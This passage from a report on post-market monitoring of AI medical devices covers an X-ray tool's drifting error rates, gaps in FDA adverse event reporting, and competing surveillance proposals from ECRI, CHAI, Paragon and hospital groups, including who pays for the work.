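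| Cause | Probable cause of the rise in portable images: six hospitals bought portable machines in May. Their portable share of emergency exams rose from 20% to 53%, while the other four stayed at 20%. Cause of the rise in emergency exams: not determined. | Purchase dates, and the portable share at each hospital |
| Not examined | Scanner software at the four hospitals that keep no change log. | Nothing. The inspector can ask those hospitals directly |
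| Action | The manufacturer warned all ten hospitals on October 20 and will collect portable images for retraining. | The warning and its date |

The margins for the error rates come from the new sample only. The margin for the rise in emergency errors, ±1.6 points, is wider because it also allows for chance variation in the approval study, which had 3,000 emergency exams.

An inspector who divided the total errors by all 4,000 readings would get an error rate of 9.0% instead of 8.7%, because emergency exams make up half of the sample but only 45% of the exams in use. The entry gives the sample sizes so that the inspector can correct for this.

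The entry is less reassuring and less conclusive than the two-line version. In it, the manufacturer says it does not know why emergency exams became more common, and a regulator should accept that answer. The missed disease is the more serious gap, and the inspector's most useful response might be to ask for a larger sample before the next report.

### What current reports contain

Existing public reports on AI devices are much less detailed than this. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023 in the FDA's main database, covering a sample of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date. The reports also often omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, with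 73% not indicating this, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices generally.

The database sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and has no category for a change in the patients. Many AI failures are also visible only across a group. Babic and colleagues describe a device that assigns an 80% probability of disease to each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill. Any single prediction could be reasonable, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. Across the group, the device predicts about 80 cases instead of 30, but a doctor who saw only one of these patients would have no event to report.

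Even the events in the database can be hard to interpret. Both deaths involved users of the same blood glucose monitor, and neither report linked the death to the device. Another report classed an event as an injury after a heart analysis missed a patient's disease, but the manufacturer later traced the error to a human analyst. In some reports on the glucose monitor, the manufacturer wrote that it could not investigate because users would not answer its questions.

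A lack of reports doesn't mean a device is safe. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA database and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found no reports for 826 of them, yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, about half of the 43 recalls in the study. Searching by product name may have missed some reports, but an inspector could not use these databases to decide which devices to examine.

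Descriptions of the reference population are often missing too. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of the public summaries for devices cleared up to July 2023 did not report the demographics of the people studied. Reporting was more common in the 2024 summaries covered by *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, where 77 of 168 (46%) reported sex, race or ethnicity, although only 26 reported race or ethnicity. Only 28 of the 168 devices had a change control plan, so the FDA's detailed questions about data sets in such plans did not apply to the other 140.

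The FDA may have received more information than these summaries contain, but a hospital that wants to compare its own patients with the approval data can't use an unpublished table. Publishing the reference table would take manufacturers little effort, since they already have it.

There is even less evidence on what happens to patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to registered prospective trials. Only three of the 1,357 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. For nearly all other devices, a regulator could ask how errors have changed since approval, but would have no earlier figure for patients' health to compare with.

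RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that device makers consider the FDA's existing controls sufficient. Those controls may well be adequate for a device that breaks, but they provide almost no information about a device that works as designed on different patients.

### Rival proposals for collecting the evidence

Babic and colleagues would keep the FDA's database and add to it. Every three months, manufacturers would submit an update on deployment conditions if those conditions had changed substantially, and they could cover covariate shift and concept drift in the same update. This schedule matches the FDA's quarterly updates of the database. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that "substantially" is vague and that inputs can change without the manufacturer's knowledge. A ten-point trigger like the one in the X-ray plan would remove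 the vagueness, but manufacturers could still be unaware of changes unless hospitals had to supply counts.

Central surveillance would collect performance data without going through the manufacturer. ECRI (2026) announced on December 3 that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Two weeks earlier, Schabacker had said that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help build the framework, but gave no timetable or price. According to a doctor's blog post, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyze 12 months of their data, and publish dashboards and evaluation reports.

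ECRI has no product to defend, and working with hospitals gives it access to the exam sources and diagnoses that manufacturers lack. What it learns about populations could still be limited, because hospitals that volunteer are likely to be large and well staffed, with patients unlike those of a rural clinic. Twelve months of data also cover each season only once, so ECRI could not compare one January with the next without earlier records.

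ECRI has separately asked hospitals and clinicians to report errors that an AI tool may have contributed to. These reports may give early warning of unexpected failures but, like the FDA's reports, would not reveal a slow change in the mix of patients.

A shared registry would let hospitals report to one another. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology firms, set out a plan for one in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*, developers fill out a standard card on a model's training data, fairness and intended use. Hospitals then add results from their own patients, using agreed metrics. The 11 founding systems include the Cleveland Clinic, Kaiser Permanente and Stanford Medicine.

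Common metrics would be a real improvement, but they aren't enough to make hospitals comparable. The X-ray tool's reported error rate could be 6.8% at one hospital and 7.8% at another solely because of the mix effect. A registry would therefore need each hospital's segment shares as well as its results. CHAI also planned to give developers a "stamp of approval" for filling out the card correctly, which buyers could mistake for a judgment on the model.

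The Paragon proposal is cheaper and narrower, concentrating on devices that could harm patients and whose outputs can vary for the same input. For devices that keep learning after sale, the manufacturer would rerun the original premarket tests after one, three, six and twelve months, then annually. For devices with built-in unpredictability, such as those using generative AI, real outputs would be monitored. Hospitals could volunteer to pool summary results in a registry.

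The reruns would cost little because the cases already have diagnoses. They would also be private, since the hospital never sees the code and the manufacturer never sees new patient records. But like the repeated tests of the clinical assistant, they would not detect a change in use, and the X-ray tool would score 6.8% every time. Paragon's criteria include whether the training data represent the patients, so the tool might still attract attention, but only after somebody had counted the exams.

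The plan would also deliberately keep reports of population changes from the FDA. Hospitals and manufacturers would review bad trends first and pass on only those caused by the device itself. Paragon Health Institute argues that this would spare the agency reports of trends "driven by population health issues and deployment failings". Too many alerts are a real danger for an agency that has lost staff, but people often dispute whether a problem comes from the device or the population. The X-ray tool's errors rose because the exams changed, yet the remedy may be to change the tool. The FDA would also rely on the manufacturer to decide which kind of problem it was.

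### Who pays

Hospitals support monitoring but don't want to bear most of the burden. In its December 2025 letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association (AHA) argued that vendors must be responsible for the tools they sell, because hospitals often can't examine how they work. It asked for vendor standards, including thresholds for further evaluation and rules on what vendors must tell users. It also warned that rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff for ongoing measurement, and suggested training and grants.

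Paragon makes a related objection to having every hospital validate its own tools. Hundreds of hospitals would repeat nearly the same study, and their combined spending could exceed what the tool cost to develop. Few hospitals have the necessary experts, and a hospital that found a problem might never tell the others. Paragon also criticizes central testing laboratories, an earlier CHAI idea, because their data might come mostly from wealthy institutions and their fees would make AI more expensive.

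These objections apply much more to diagnoses than to counts. Once a hospital has written the query, a monthly table of exams by source and machine type takes almost no staff time. Reading 4,000 X-rays a quarter for diagnoses, at three minutes each, takes 200 hours, or 20 hours for each of ten hospitals. The manufacturer could reasonably pay for that time, since all ten hospitals use its product and the results support its report.

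Research could further reduce the burden of monitoring. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes a program to develop tools that detect changes in a device's inputs and help explain changes in its performance. If the FDA released these tools for free, a small hospital would not have to design its own monitoring.

A regulator could require the counts from every hospital and collect diagnoses from a rotating sample that includes small hospitals, with the manufacturer paying for the readings. Exempting small hospitals would be the simplest response to their lack of staff, but it would leave out some of the patients who differ most from those in the approval data.
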